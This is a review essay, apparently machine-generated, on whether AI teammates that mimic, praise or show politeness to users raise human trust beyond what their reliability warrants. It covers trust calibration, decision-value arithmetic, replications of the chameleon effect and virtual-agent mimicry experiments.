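# Engineered Rapport and Human Trust in AI Teammates

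## What calibrated trust is and how a friendly manner could distort it

An AI teammate is a software agent that shares a task with people. It proposes actions, raises alarms or answers questions, and a person decides what to do with the output. The team's performance depends on how often the agent is right and how well the person can tell its correct outputs from its mistakes. But people tend to like and trust partners who copy their gestures, move in time with them or speak warmly, and engineers can build these behaviours into software. Researchers in psychology, robotics and military human factors have therefore asked whether a friendly manner makes people trust an AI agent more even when the agent is no better at its job.

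In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 2, an experiment in which AI tools suggested courses of action to air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of humans alone, according to *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025). Air Force tests of AI for targeting have also produced hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An officer using such tools therefore gets a lot of advice quickly and should reject some of it.

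Now suppose the tool recommends engaging an aircraft that it labels hostile, but the officer's reading of the radar track leaves some doubt. The officer can accept the recommendation, spend scarce time checking it, or override it. Suppose also that the tool has spent the past hour echoing the officer's phrasing and praising their decisions. The echoing and praise carry no information about the aircraft, but they might make the officer more likely to accept the recommendation.

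### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is whether the person then accepts the agent's output, checks it or overrides it. Reliability is how often the agent is right or succeeds at a given task.

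People's trust in a machine can differ from their reliance on it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes accept advice from a system they have reservations about, a finding that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws from earlier research. A questionnaire showing that people trust a friendly agent more therefore does not establish whether they follow it more.

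Calibration is the match between trust and what the agent can do. Overtrust is trust above what the agent's reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See's word is "distrust") is trust below it. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If an agent gets much worse and trust barely changes, resolution is poor. They define specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. Suppose a tool classifies airliners correctly 98% of the time and small drones 60% of the time. An officer who trusts it equally on both might trust it the right amount on average, but too little on every airliner and too much on every drone. Calibrated trust in the full sense rises and falls with reliability across tasks and from one piece of advice to the next.

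Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the behaviours that go with each error. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A manufacturer who made an agent more charming to increase acceptance, without measuring whether users still caught its errors, would come close to abuse.

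The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, recount how the ship lost its GPS signal when an antenna cable frayed. The autopilot switched to dead reckoning, which did not correct for wind and tide, and the display did not show the change prominently. The crew kept steering by the display until the ship ran aground off Nantucket. Their trust may well have suited the system on an ordinary day, but it did not drop when the system became less capable. Air-defence crews have shown a similar tendency, known as automation bias, to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, with deadly results.

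### How warmth could pass for competence

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could trust the autopilot without liking it. Separating the reasons for trusting someone helps show where liking might matter. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed three in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the person trusting them believes they want to do that person good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the perception that they keep to principles the person trusting them finds acceptable.

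Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with excellent judgement but no attachment to the employee might use a confided mistake against them, while a well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the company could seriously damage the employee's career. Each quality can be present without the others. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to a customer.

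An affiliative cue is behaviour that signals liking or closeness, such as mimicry, praise or warmth, and carries no information about competence. In this model, it is at most evidence about benevolence. Even that is doubtful for software because, as Lee and See point out, automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. The hypothesis under test is that affiliative cues raise perceived benevolence, which in turn raises perceived ability. The officer in the example would come to feel that the tool is on their side, and therefore that it is probably right about the aircraft.

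The spillover does not follow from the model of Mayer and colleagues. In their account, benevolence adds to trust directly, so a friendly agent could earn more trust without changing anyone's estimate of its accuracy. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking participants how often the agent was right, separately from how much they trust it. The questionnaire in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, has one question on how likely people would be to follow an adviser and another on how often it was wrong.

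There are decent reasons to expect a friendly manner to affect trust. Lee and See describe three processes behind trust: analysis of the evidence, analogy with familiar categories, and feeling. They argue that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling, and that people rely on feeling when a system is too complex to understand. They also review evidence that surface features with no obvious link to capability affect trust. In one survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. In target detection, more realistic imagery increased both trust and reliance on the machine's cues. None of these features is a social cue, so the evidence shows that irrelevant features can shift trust, but not that warmth in particular does. The chameleon effect is more relevant. People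 unwittingly copy one another's mannerisms and come to like those who copy them, though liking someone is different from believing they can do a task such as reading a radar track.

Other findings point against the hypothesis. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on human teams in which perceived competence mainly governs whether people delegate a task or accept a partner's output, while perceived benevolence and integrity mainly govern whether they share information. If the same holds for machines, users would share more information with a friendly agent but accept few more of its outputs. The paper also notes that people forgive capable partners their occasional mistakes but withdraw quickly when they infer deception, so a cue that users recognise as a tactic could backfire.

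Mayer and colleagues predicted that benevolence would matter more to trust as a relationship develops, which suggests that a single laboratory session could understate the effect of months of friendly service. But over those months, people would also see the agent make errors. Lee and See report that faults reliably lower trust, that bad experiences count for more than good ones, and that early unreliability has a lasting effect. It is hard to predict from theory whether friendliness or errors would affect trust more over a long deployment.

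### What a friendly cue does to a team's results

Suppose a cue does make people more accepting. Whether that is bad depends on which advice they accept, and a small calculation shows how.

Take a decision with two options, such as hostile or friendly, so that rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly. The agent is right with probability $p$. The person accepts right advice at rate $a$ and wrong advice at rate $b$. The team is correct when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, which gives an accuracy of

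$$pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

Suppose a cue makes the person more likely to agree with the agent whether it is right or wrong, raising both $a$ and $b$ by $d$. Accuracy rises by $pd$ from the cases where the agent is right and falls by $(1-p)d$ from the cases where it is wrong, for a net change of $d(2p-1)$. This is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, so some unearned trust makes the team more accurate if the agent is right more often than not.

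Accuracy counts all errors alike, though. Let accepting right advice gain $G$ compared with rejecting it, and let accepting wrong advice cost $C$ compared with rejecting it. The change in value per decision is then

$$d\,[pG - (1-p)C].$$

With $p = 0.9$, $G = 1$, $C = 20$ and $d = 0.1$, the agent is right in 90 of 100 decisions and wrong in 10. The cue leads the person to accept nine more pieces of right advice, which gains 9, and one more piece of wrong advice, which loses 20. The team makes eight more correct decisions but ends up 11 units worse off, or −0.11 per decision. Indiscriminate trust can thus increase the number of correct decisions and still do harm where errors are serious. A blanket rise in acceptance produces a net loss when the agent's reliability is below the break-even point, $p = C/(G+C)$, which is about 95% here.

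The example assumes that $a$ and $b$ rise by the same amount, and they often won't. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separately measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong (discrimination, $d'$) and how readily they accept advice in general (the criterion, $c$). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to define over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as the opposite fault. A friendly cue that carries no information should shift the criterion without changing discrimination.

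If a user already accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, loosening their criterion by a quarter of a standard deviation raises those rates to about 97% and 69%. The user was already accepting nearly all the right advice, so most of the additional advice they accept is wrong. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, accuracy falls slightly, even though $p$ is well above one half. Extra warmth is therefore most dangerous with users who already trust the agent a lot.

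Many users are far from that point. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and other tasks. When people's first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When their first judgement was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time and followed the bad advice the other 20%. The standard formulas applied to these pooled averages give a $d'$ of roughly 0.4 and a $c$ of roughly 0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and a marked reluctance to accept advice. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done considerably better simply by taking more of its advice.

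The strongest argument for a friendly manner is probably that, when undertrust is common and the agent is much better than its user, a nudge towards acceptance improves results even if it carries no information.

But in the same data, the agent's overall reliability makes the nudge look better than it is. A cue can change little when person and agent already agree, so its value depends on how often the agent is right when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time overall. Disagreements in which it was right made up 21% of all cases, and disagreements in which it was wrong made up 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements. At 77% reliability, a blanket rise in acceptance does net harm once the harm from a wrong acceptance is more than about 3.3 times the benefit of a right one. At 62%, the threshold is about 1.6, which many medical and military errors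 exceed.

A change to an agent can also raise $a$ without raising $b$. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of AI help. Showing the assistant's verdict, confidence and explanation led to over-reliance. Showing only search results and evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. There is little reason to expect a compliment to work this way, because praise has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", makes sense in terms of $a$ and $b$.

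### What an experiment has to separate

To show that a cue raises trust independently of reliability, researchers have to vary the two separately. In the simplest design, they randomly assign participants to a friendly or neutral agent and make the agent either more or less accurate, so that all four combinations occur. They then record whether participants accept or reject each piece of advice and whether the advice was right.

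A study that omits any part of this design can't settle the question. If the agent is always right, researchers can't observe how people respond to its errors. If the friendly agent also explains itself better, they can't separate the effect of its warmth from the effect of the extra information. And if they measure only overall accuracy, a general rise in acceptance looks like an improvement for any agent that is right more than half the time. Varying reliability also shows how many percentage points of real competence would have the same effect as the friendly cue. It can also reveal a subtler harm, in which people with a friendly agent respond less to the difference between a good agent and a poor one.

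Parasuraman and Miller ran an early experiment similar to this. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, flew a simulator while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults. The aid was correct on either 60% or 80% of malfunctions. The polite version gave a five-second warning before advising, kept quiet if the operator was already doing the right thing, and waited for one query to finish before starting another. The rude version interrupted and hurried people. Politeness improved both diagnosis and rated trust at each level of reliability. Operators with the polite, 60%-reliable aid diagnosed faults almost as well as those with the rude, 80%-reliable one.

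Courtesy appeared to have nearly the same effect as 20 points of extra reliability. However, the sample was small, and without a neutral version for comparison, the result may reflect harm from rudeness rather than a benefit from courtesy. Interruptions can also disrupt work whatever their tone. Parasuraman and Miller checked this with a control group that received general reminders and found no significant effect of intrusiveness, but the group had only four members. Most importantly for calibrated trust, they measured correct diagnoses and trust ratings but did not report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so the result could reflect either sharper judgement or blanket acceptance.

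A later experiment, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), again tested good and bad etiquette at both 60% and 80% reliability. Participants trusted the well-mannered automation, but in some conditions they performed better with the ill-mannered kind. Good etiquette therefore seems to raise trust more dependably than it improves performance.

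Even a well-crossed design can mislead if people's expectations produce the result, which is called an expectancy effect. Research on rapport is unusually prone to this. Suppose a confederate, who poses as a participant but follows the experimenter's instructions, copies the posture of half the participants. The confederate knows whom they are copying and may unintentionally smile at those people more, so any extra trust could come from the smiling. Participants who guess the study's purpose may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants.

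The usual defence is blinding, in which researchers keep participants, and as far as possible the people who deal with them, from knowing who is in which condition. A confederate who mimics participants has to know they are doing it, though they need not know the hypothesis. Software removes much of this difficulty because a program can mimic one participant and not another while behaving identically in every other way.

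Preregistration guards against choosing a study's main outcome after seeing the data. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size, measures and planned analysis, including which measure is the main outcome. A study of rapport might measure liking, felt closeness, rated trust, acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice. If a cue has no effect and the five measures are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the conventional 5% threshold is about 23%. Without preregistration, a team can present that measure as its main outcome and report a discovery.

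## Being copied by another person and the chameleon effect

The chameleon effect is people's tendency to unintentionally copy the postures, gestures and expressions of whoever they are with. Chartrand and Bargh (1999) named it in *The Chameleon Effect* and argued that copying acts as social glue because people like those who copy them. They used separate experiments to test whether people copy each other and whether being copied increases liking. Either could be true without the other. An engineer designing an AI teammate needs only the claim about liking to hold, because software can be programmed to copy people.

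### Do people copy strangers?

In Experiment 1, 35 students at New York University spent about ten minutes with each of two strangers, describing magazine photographs together. Both strangers were confederates. One rubbed their face throughout and the other shook a foot; one smiled and the other kept a neutral expression. Neither made much eye contact, and the smiling confederate never smiled at the student, to give students little reason to try to make friends. The camera recorded only the student, so the judges who counted the student's movements could not see what the confederate was doing.

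Students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling confederate and 0.36 times with the neutral one. They rubbed their faces more with the face-rubbing confederate (p < .025) and shook their feet more with the foot-shaking one, though the foot-shaking difference alone just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). When the experimenter asked afterwards, none of them had noticed either mannerism.

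Chartrand and Bargh explain this copying by a perception-behaviour link. In their account, seeing an action activates the same mental representation that a person uses to perform it, which makes the person more likely to do it, even without a motive. Foot shaking and face rubbing therefore test the theory better than smiling, since people have many social reasons to return a smile but almost none to copy someone shaking a foot.

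The copying of those two mannerisms did not replicate. Förster, Röseler and Felser, in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*, preregistered a repeat of Experiment 1 and began collecting data in November 2022. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the 1999 paper and gives the outcome as mixed, because participants copied smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing. Förster describes the replication as a partial success and acknowledges limitations in how he ran it, so the failure isn't decisive. But it fits a wider pattern. Oomen, in *Possibilities of imitation*, reviews the factors that supposedly make people imitate more or less and finds the evidence for most of them mixed or preliminary.

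None of this bears directly on whether people like those who copy them.

### Do people like those who copy them?

Experiment 2 reversed the roles. Seventy-two students described photographs with a female confederate for 15 minutes. She mirrored the posture, movements and mannerisms of 37 students, and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with both feet on the floor for the other 35. In both conditions she kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact. The students then rated on 9-point scales how likable she was and how smoothly the interaction went, with these two questions hidden among eight others about the photographs and the task.

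Copied students gave the confederate a mean likability rating of 6.62, compared with 5.91 from uncopied students (p = .02). For smoothness, the means were 6.76 and 6.02 (p = .05). The difference in liking is about 0.56 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen copied student would rate the confederate higher than a randomly chosen uncopied student would roughly 65% of the time. Only one of the 37 copied students noticed a shared mannerism (crossed legs), and she did not think it was copying.

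*Mimicry and Prosocial Behavior* (van Baaren, Holland, Kawakami and van Knippenberg, 2004) provides the best-known evidence on how being copied affects behaviour. Students gave their opinions of some advertisements while a member of the research team roughly mirrored the posture and limb positions of half of them. A few minutes later, the experimenter dropped six pens as if by accident. Copied students were two to three times as likely as the others to pick them up, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by Bownds (2008).

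*Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) summarises follow-up experiments in which copied people were also more helpful to an experimenter who had never copied them, and gave more to charity whether or not the charity had any connection with the copier. These results complicate the link between copying and trust, because someone who becomes more generous to everybody may just feel more sociable, without having formed a higher opinion of the person who copied them.

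### How the claim about liking has fared

Hale and Hamilton found ten studies that measured how much people liked someone who had copied them. In some of these studies, a computer-generated character did the copying instead of a person. Only five of the ten showed a direct link between being copied and liking, and the list would not have included unpublished studies that failed to find one.

A tally of five out of ten is compatible with a real, modest effect. If the true effect were as large as in Experiment 2, a study of the same size would still miss it about one time in three, and if the effect were somewhat smaller, half of such studies would miss it. The tally is also compatible with a much weaker effect that selective publication has inflated.

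Meta-analyses address the problem of small samples by averaging results instead of counting successes. A set of meta-analyses in 2016 covered experiments on interpersonal coordination, which includes both copying someone and moving in time with them. The positive effects on how people regarded and treated each other were robust, and the exceptions concerned people's own inner states. But averaging can't remove a flaw that most of the experiments share, and a couple of possible shared flaws are discussed below.

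Some later experiments also supported the effect. Bretter and colleagues (2023) found broad support for the claim that non-verbal copying improves people's evaluations of the copier. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* (2023) describes field experiments in a hotel and a grocery shop in which staff repeated customers' words. In one analysis of 46 people, direct ratings averaged 6.41 with copying and 5.61 without. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.69 standard deviations, or from almost no effect to a very large one.

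Other results gave the claim less support. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders* (2022), Erwin, Liu and colleagues, including Chartrand, ran a close variant of Experiment 2 with 118 women, 31 of whom had a history of an eating disorder. Across the whole sample, copied women liked the confederate less than uncopied women did, and they found the interaction less smooth (p = .012).

The published statistics for liking don't quite agree. The F value of 3.40 corresponds to a p of about .07, but the stated p of .034 and effect size both fit an F of about 4.6, so the F value is probably a misprint. Either way, the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in 1999. Erwin and colleagues did not have anyone rate how well the confederates copied, and they suggest that the copying may have been too subtle to work. That could explain a null result, but it less easily explains why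 people would like the confederate less when copied.

*Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 180 women. Over two sessions totalling 20 minutes, a confederate responded to each change in the participant's posture after three to five seconds. She copied the movement with some participants and made a different one with the others, for example crossing her legs when the participant leaned forward. Participants then stopped an approaching stick figure at a comfortable distance, rated how willing they were to help the confederate, and could donate some of their ten-euro payment to Doctors Without Borders without being observed.

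Participants' own empathy predicted these outcomes better than being copied did. Rauchbauer and colleagues compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. After correction for multiple comparisons, the Bayes factors favoring models with empathy-related traits over the model with copying alone were 6 for closeness to the confederate, 290 for donations and more than 60,000 for willingness to help.

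The huge factors need careful reading because they compare empathy with copying and do not directly measure copying against nothing. Unsurprisingly, people who describe themselves as caring are more willing to help. The supplementary ratings are more telling, since Rauchbauer and colleagues found no effect on how likeable the confederate seemed.

*The spillover effect of mimicry* (Muniak, Genschow and colleagues, 2024) tested van Baaren's spillover claim in the field, using verbal copying and charity donations. Being copied by one person made people more generous towards another, but Bayesian analyses showed that the effect was smaller than expected from earlier research and theory.

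A more direct test of the 2004 experiments is under way. *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*, by Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues, has in-principle acceptance from *Psychological Science* as a direct replication and extension. This means the journal has approved the method in advance and committed to publishing the results regardless of what they are. No results appear to have been published as of December 2026.

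### The confederate and the control condition

Chartrand and Bargh's confederates knew which students they were copying, though not the specific hypothesis. Chartrand and Bargh videotaped 22 of the sessions, 11 from each condition, to check whether the confederates acted more warmly towards the students they copied. Two judges rated each confederate's eye contact, smiling, friendliness and apparent liking for the student. None of the four ratings differed significantly between conditions, and three were slightly lower on average in the copying condition.

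That offers only limited reassurance, because with 11 sessions per condition, the check was likely to detect only a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the size of the effect on liking. The friendliness scale also seems to have been too coarse, since all 11 copying sessions received the same average score of 3 out of 6. Rauchbauer and colleagues planned a similar check, but technical problems made most of their recordings unusable.

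Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, write that an ideal confederate would hold the same conversation with everyone and copy selected movements without any change in smiles, gaze or tone of voice. This takes considerable acting skill, and the effort of copying may alter how the confederate converses. Some participants are also easier to copy than others, and a confederate may copy more when they like the participant.

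The control condition is a problem even if the confederate performs perfectly. In Experiment 2, the comparison partner sat still. To keep her from seeming stiff, Chartrand and Bargh told confederates to sit in a relaxed way in both conditions. But a relaxed partner who never responds may still seem cold. Rauchbauer and colleagues suggest that such a partner could put people off, which would make being copied seem pleasant by comparison.

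A partner who moves as much as the copier but does something different isn't a neutral comparison either. In a cosmetics-shop experiment that Wicher and colleagues review, a confederate posing as a salesperson copied customers, stayed still or made opposite movements. Customers spent more and rated the service higher with the still salesperson than with the one who made opposite movements. In the experiment by Rauchbauer and colleagues, the comparison partner responded to every posture change with the same delay as the copier. If people enjoy a prompt response, one would expect no difference between the groups, because both received it.

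So it is unclear whether people like a partner more for copying them or less for being unresponsive. The etiquette experiment by Parasuraman and Miller left the same ambiguity. This matters in practice because, if the difference comes from unresponsiveness, adding mimicry to an agent that already reacts normally to its user would gain nothing.

Hale and Hamilton describe one study that offers a hint of this. US Latino participants, whose culture emphasises social harmony, felt anxious when an interviewer did not copy them, while Anglo participants did not.

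### Why being copied might please

Wicher and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is a specialised mechanism that responds when another person's movements match one's own. The second is social learning, in which people form an impression of a partner from the partner's behaviour, and being copied shapes that impression much as discovering a shared taste in music would. The third is general predictability, the idea that people enjoy whatever their brains can easily predict, including the movements of a partner who copies them.

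Ordinary copying cannot separate the effects of similarity and contingency, because the copier makes a similar movement and makes it in response to the other person's. *Is It What You Do, or When You Do It?* (Catmur and Heyes, 2013) varied the two independently in a computerised task. Similarity meant that the movement participants saw matched the one they had made, and contingency meant that it reliably depended on theirs, whatever form it took. Contingency increased enjoyment of the task, felt closeness to others and helping, while similarity had no positive effect.

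This weakens the case for a specialised response to matching movements and makes the null result of Rauchbauer and colleagues easier to understand. Wicher and colleagues cite two further studies suggesting that responding to someone's movement, without reproducing it, may be enough to increase liking.

The evidence is mixed, however. Rauchbauer and colleagues chose their comparison condition because their group had found in an earlier experiment that closeness and helping did depend on making the same movement. Bretter and colleagues found that the effect of copying on likability was statistically mediated by how similar participants felt the copier was to them. This analysis can't establish that the feeling of similarity caused the liking, but the result fits social learning better than it fits pure contingency.

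Wicher and colleagues regard social learning as the most promising account at present. It can explain why copying sometimes backfires, since the same behaviour can support different conclusions about the person doing it. People dislike copiers when they notice the copying, and both too little and too much copying may make a bad impression. In experiments that Hale and Hamilton review, people copied by someone of another race, or by someone in the role of leader, did worse on a later test of mental control than people copied by someone of their own race or by a follower. People who played an economic game competitively or for their own gain liked a copier no more than a non-copier. Hale and Hamilton suggest that people like being copied only where they would expect it.

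It is far from clear that anyone expects a decision aid to copy them. If mimicry works because it is contingent on what the other person does, the closest equivalent in software would be a prompt acknowledgement of what the user has just done. Unlike mimicry for its own sake, this would usefully confirm that the system has registered the input.

### Trust and competence

Most of these experiments measured liking, smoothness of interaction, closeness or generosity. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, these measures relate mainly to benevolence. They don't measure what the copied person thinks of the copier's ability.

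A few studies measured trust, with inconsistent results. In a negotiation experiment that Hale and Hamilton describe, some participants were told to copy their partner. The more time they said they had spent copying, the more their partner trusted them, and greater trust was associated with a better chance of closing a deal. Their partners did not like them any better. The amount of copying was self-reported, so negotiators may have copied more when the conversation was already going well. In the supplementary analyses by Rauchbauer and colleagues, participants who were more inclined to take other people's perspectives rated the confederate as more trustworthy. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (2022) used copied facial expressions to make 653 participants like or dislike someone, then measured their judgments of that person's morality, which is closer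 to integrity than to skill.

There is even less evidence about competence, and some of it is very old. Chartrand and Bargh describe a 1969 experiment by Dabbs in which a confederate copied the gestures of one of two interviewers. The copied interviewer considered the confederate better informed and his ideas sounder, but did not like him more. Of these results, this one is closest to the worry about AI teammates, although copying was expected to raise estimates of ability by first increasing liking. A second experiment by Dabbs gave unclear results. Later studies in Hale and Hamilton's review found that people rated copiers as more persuasive, but in at least one of them the copiers were no better at getting people to agree.

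Recent work suggests that copying someone might even lower the copier's standing with observers. In *Mimickees are perceived as more competent and receive higher donations than mimickers*, Muniak, Genschow and colleagues report that people who are copied come across as more competent than those who copy them.

None of these experiments varied how often the copier was right or recorded whether people who were copied accepted more of the copier's mistakes.

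## Virtual agents that copy head movements

A virtual agent is a computer-generated character controlled by software, unlike an avatar, which a person controls. Virtual agents let researchers test mimicry without a confederate. They also resemble an AI teammate more than a confederate does, so experiments with them are more relevant to whether building mimicry into software could raise trust.

### How software copies a person

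A head can nod (pitch), turn from side to side (yaw) and tilt towards a shoulder (roll). A sensor tracks these three angles, and a program applies them to the agent's head after a fixed delay. Let $p(t)$, $y(t)$ and $r(t)$ be the participant's pitch, yaw and roll at time $t$, measured relative to their own body. An agent that faces the participant and copies them like a mirror, $\tau$ seconds later, has the angles

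$$\big(p(t-\tau),\; -y(t-\tau),\; -r(t-\tau)\big)$$

relative to its own body. The signs of yaw and roll flip because the two are face to face. When the participant turns left, a mirror image turns to its own right.

In the control condition, the agent replays head movements recorded from someone else, so it still moves like a person but its movements are unrelated to the participant's. The agent's voice, script and blinking follow the same rules in both conditions, so it can't act more warmly towards the people it copies.

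The recording also provides a better comparison than a confederate who sits still, because the agent has no habit of copying to suppress. Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020), in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, point out that if people ordinarily copy each other without trying, a confederate who must not copy has to suppress that habit, and participants may notice the strain. A confederate experiment would then compare more mimicry than usual with less than usual, which overstates what mimicry adds to a normal conversation.

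Besides being more similar to the participant's, the copying agent's movements depend on what the participant does, while the recording's do not. Comparing only these two therefore can't show whether people respond to the similarity or just to the dependence. Catmur and Heyes found that dependence alone was enough to produce a response in their computerised task.

A person operating the agent can also reintroduce human influence. Wicher and colleagues describe an experiment by Hasler and colleagues in which Israeli participants talked with a virtual character who appeared to be Palestinian. Participants felt more empathy for the character and liked it more when it copied their posture. But a hidden operator controlled both the character's posture and the timing of its speech, and may have timed the replies better for the participants it copied.

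### A more persuasive agent

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) was the first study to test whether people respond to mimicry by a virtual agent. According to *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005), 69 students wore a virtual-reality headset and watched an agent speak for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the agent repeated their own head movements after a four-second delay, and for the others it repeated the previous participant's.

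The agent was crude by current standards. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005) describes a head and shoulders that blinked at random and moved its lips according to the loudness of a recorded voice. The students knew it was not human, but those it copied found it more persuasive and rated its traits more positively. Bailenson reports in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* that they also looked at it more. This extra attention could explain some of the persuasion, since people who watch a speaker may take in more of the argument.

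Eight students noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. Only students in the copying condition could notice it, so this removed nearly a quarter of that group and nobody from the control group. In a later experiment by the same laboratory, which Wicher and colleagues summarise, people who noticed that an agent was copying them rated it low on trustworthiness and warmth. If the eight students felt the same way about their agent, including them would have reduced the apparent benefit of mimicry.

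Students rated the agent's congeniality, knowledgeability and sincerity, which correspond loosely to benevolence, ability and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model. It is impossible to tell from a higher overall score whether they thought the agent was better informed or just nicer. Whether a security policy is good is a matter of opinion, so nobody could say whether the students who agreed with the agent had trusted it too much.

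### Trust in games and mazes

Verberne, Ham and colleagues (2013), in *Trusting digital chameleons*, measured trust more directly in an experiment on virtual agents for cars. Participants played an investment game and a route-planning game with agents that either copied their head movements or did not. Participants liked and trusted the copying agent more in the route-planning game, but copying had no effect on liking or trust in the investment game.

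Route planning is closer than investing to the work of a decision aid, so this result is mildly worrying. However, Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, describe copying as helping one of two characters and not the other. If each game had its own character, the experiment can't show whether the game or the character made the difference. Hale and Hamilton add that a follow-up by Verberne and colleagues, which combined mimicry with similar goals and appearance, also had inconsistent results across measures of trust.

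Hale and Hamilton's two studies are the most careful in this literature. In Study 1, participants sat at a desk opposite a life-sized agent on a projector screen, with motion sensors on their forehead and upper back. Participant and agent took turns describing photographs for 30 seconds at a time. Each participant met two agents, Anna and Becky. One agent copied the participant's head and torso movements, and the other replayed movements from a pilot session. The copying was delayed by one second for some participants and three seconds for others. Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who noticed the copying, which left 50 participants, 25 at each delay.

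Participants felt more rapport with the copying agent, giving it an average of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for the other agent (p = .02). Their trust ratings averaged 0.65 for the copying agent and 0.62 for the other, a difference that was not significant (p = .17). Copying also had no significant effect on perceived similarity, the smoothness of the interaction or any of four ratings of closeness.

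The evidence for an effect on rapport is weak, with a Bayes factor of only about 3. Rapport was also one of eight ratings, and if the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among them would be 34%.

Hale and Hamilton therefore preregistered Study 2. Forty participants from European or East Asian backgrounds each met four agents, two with a European appearance and two with an East Asian appearance. One agent of each appearance copied the participant's movements with a three-second delay. Participants also completed a virtual maze in which they could approach an agent and choose whether to follow its advice. The results below are averaged over both appearances.

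| Measure | Copying agent | Non-copying agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | .13 |
| Rapport (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.70 | .31 |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | .06 |
| Approached the agent in the maze | 83% | 82% | .67 |
| Followed the agent's advice | 63% | 63% | .85 |

None of the differences was significant. For rapport, the Bayes factor was 3.74 in favour of no effect. The Bayes factors for the other measures also favoured no effect, though some only slightly; all were at least 1.6. It made no difference whether the agent appeared to share the participant's background. Hale and Hamilton conclude that the rapport result in Study 1 may have been a false positive.

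Study 2 deserves more weight because it was preregistered, but it is less decisive than Hale and Hamilton suggest. They calculated that 40 participants would give a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 1, which seems too high. In Study 1, with 50 participants, the rapport effect was only 2.35 standard errors from zero. With 40, a true effect of the same size would be between 2.1 and 3 standard errors from zero, depending on how much using two agents of each kind helped. The chance of detecting it would be roughly 50% to 85%.

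Trust ratings favoured the copying agent by about three points out of 100 in both studies, and combining the two p-values gives about .02. This overstates the evidence, because trust was picked out after the results were seen. It is still plausible that copying very slightly raises how much people say they trust an agent.

The evidence that copying changed what people did is weaker. People followed the copying agent's advice almost exactly as often as the other agent's. The spread of the scores suggests that Study 2 could have missed a true rise of about five percentage points, but probably not one of ten.

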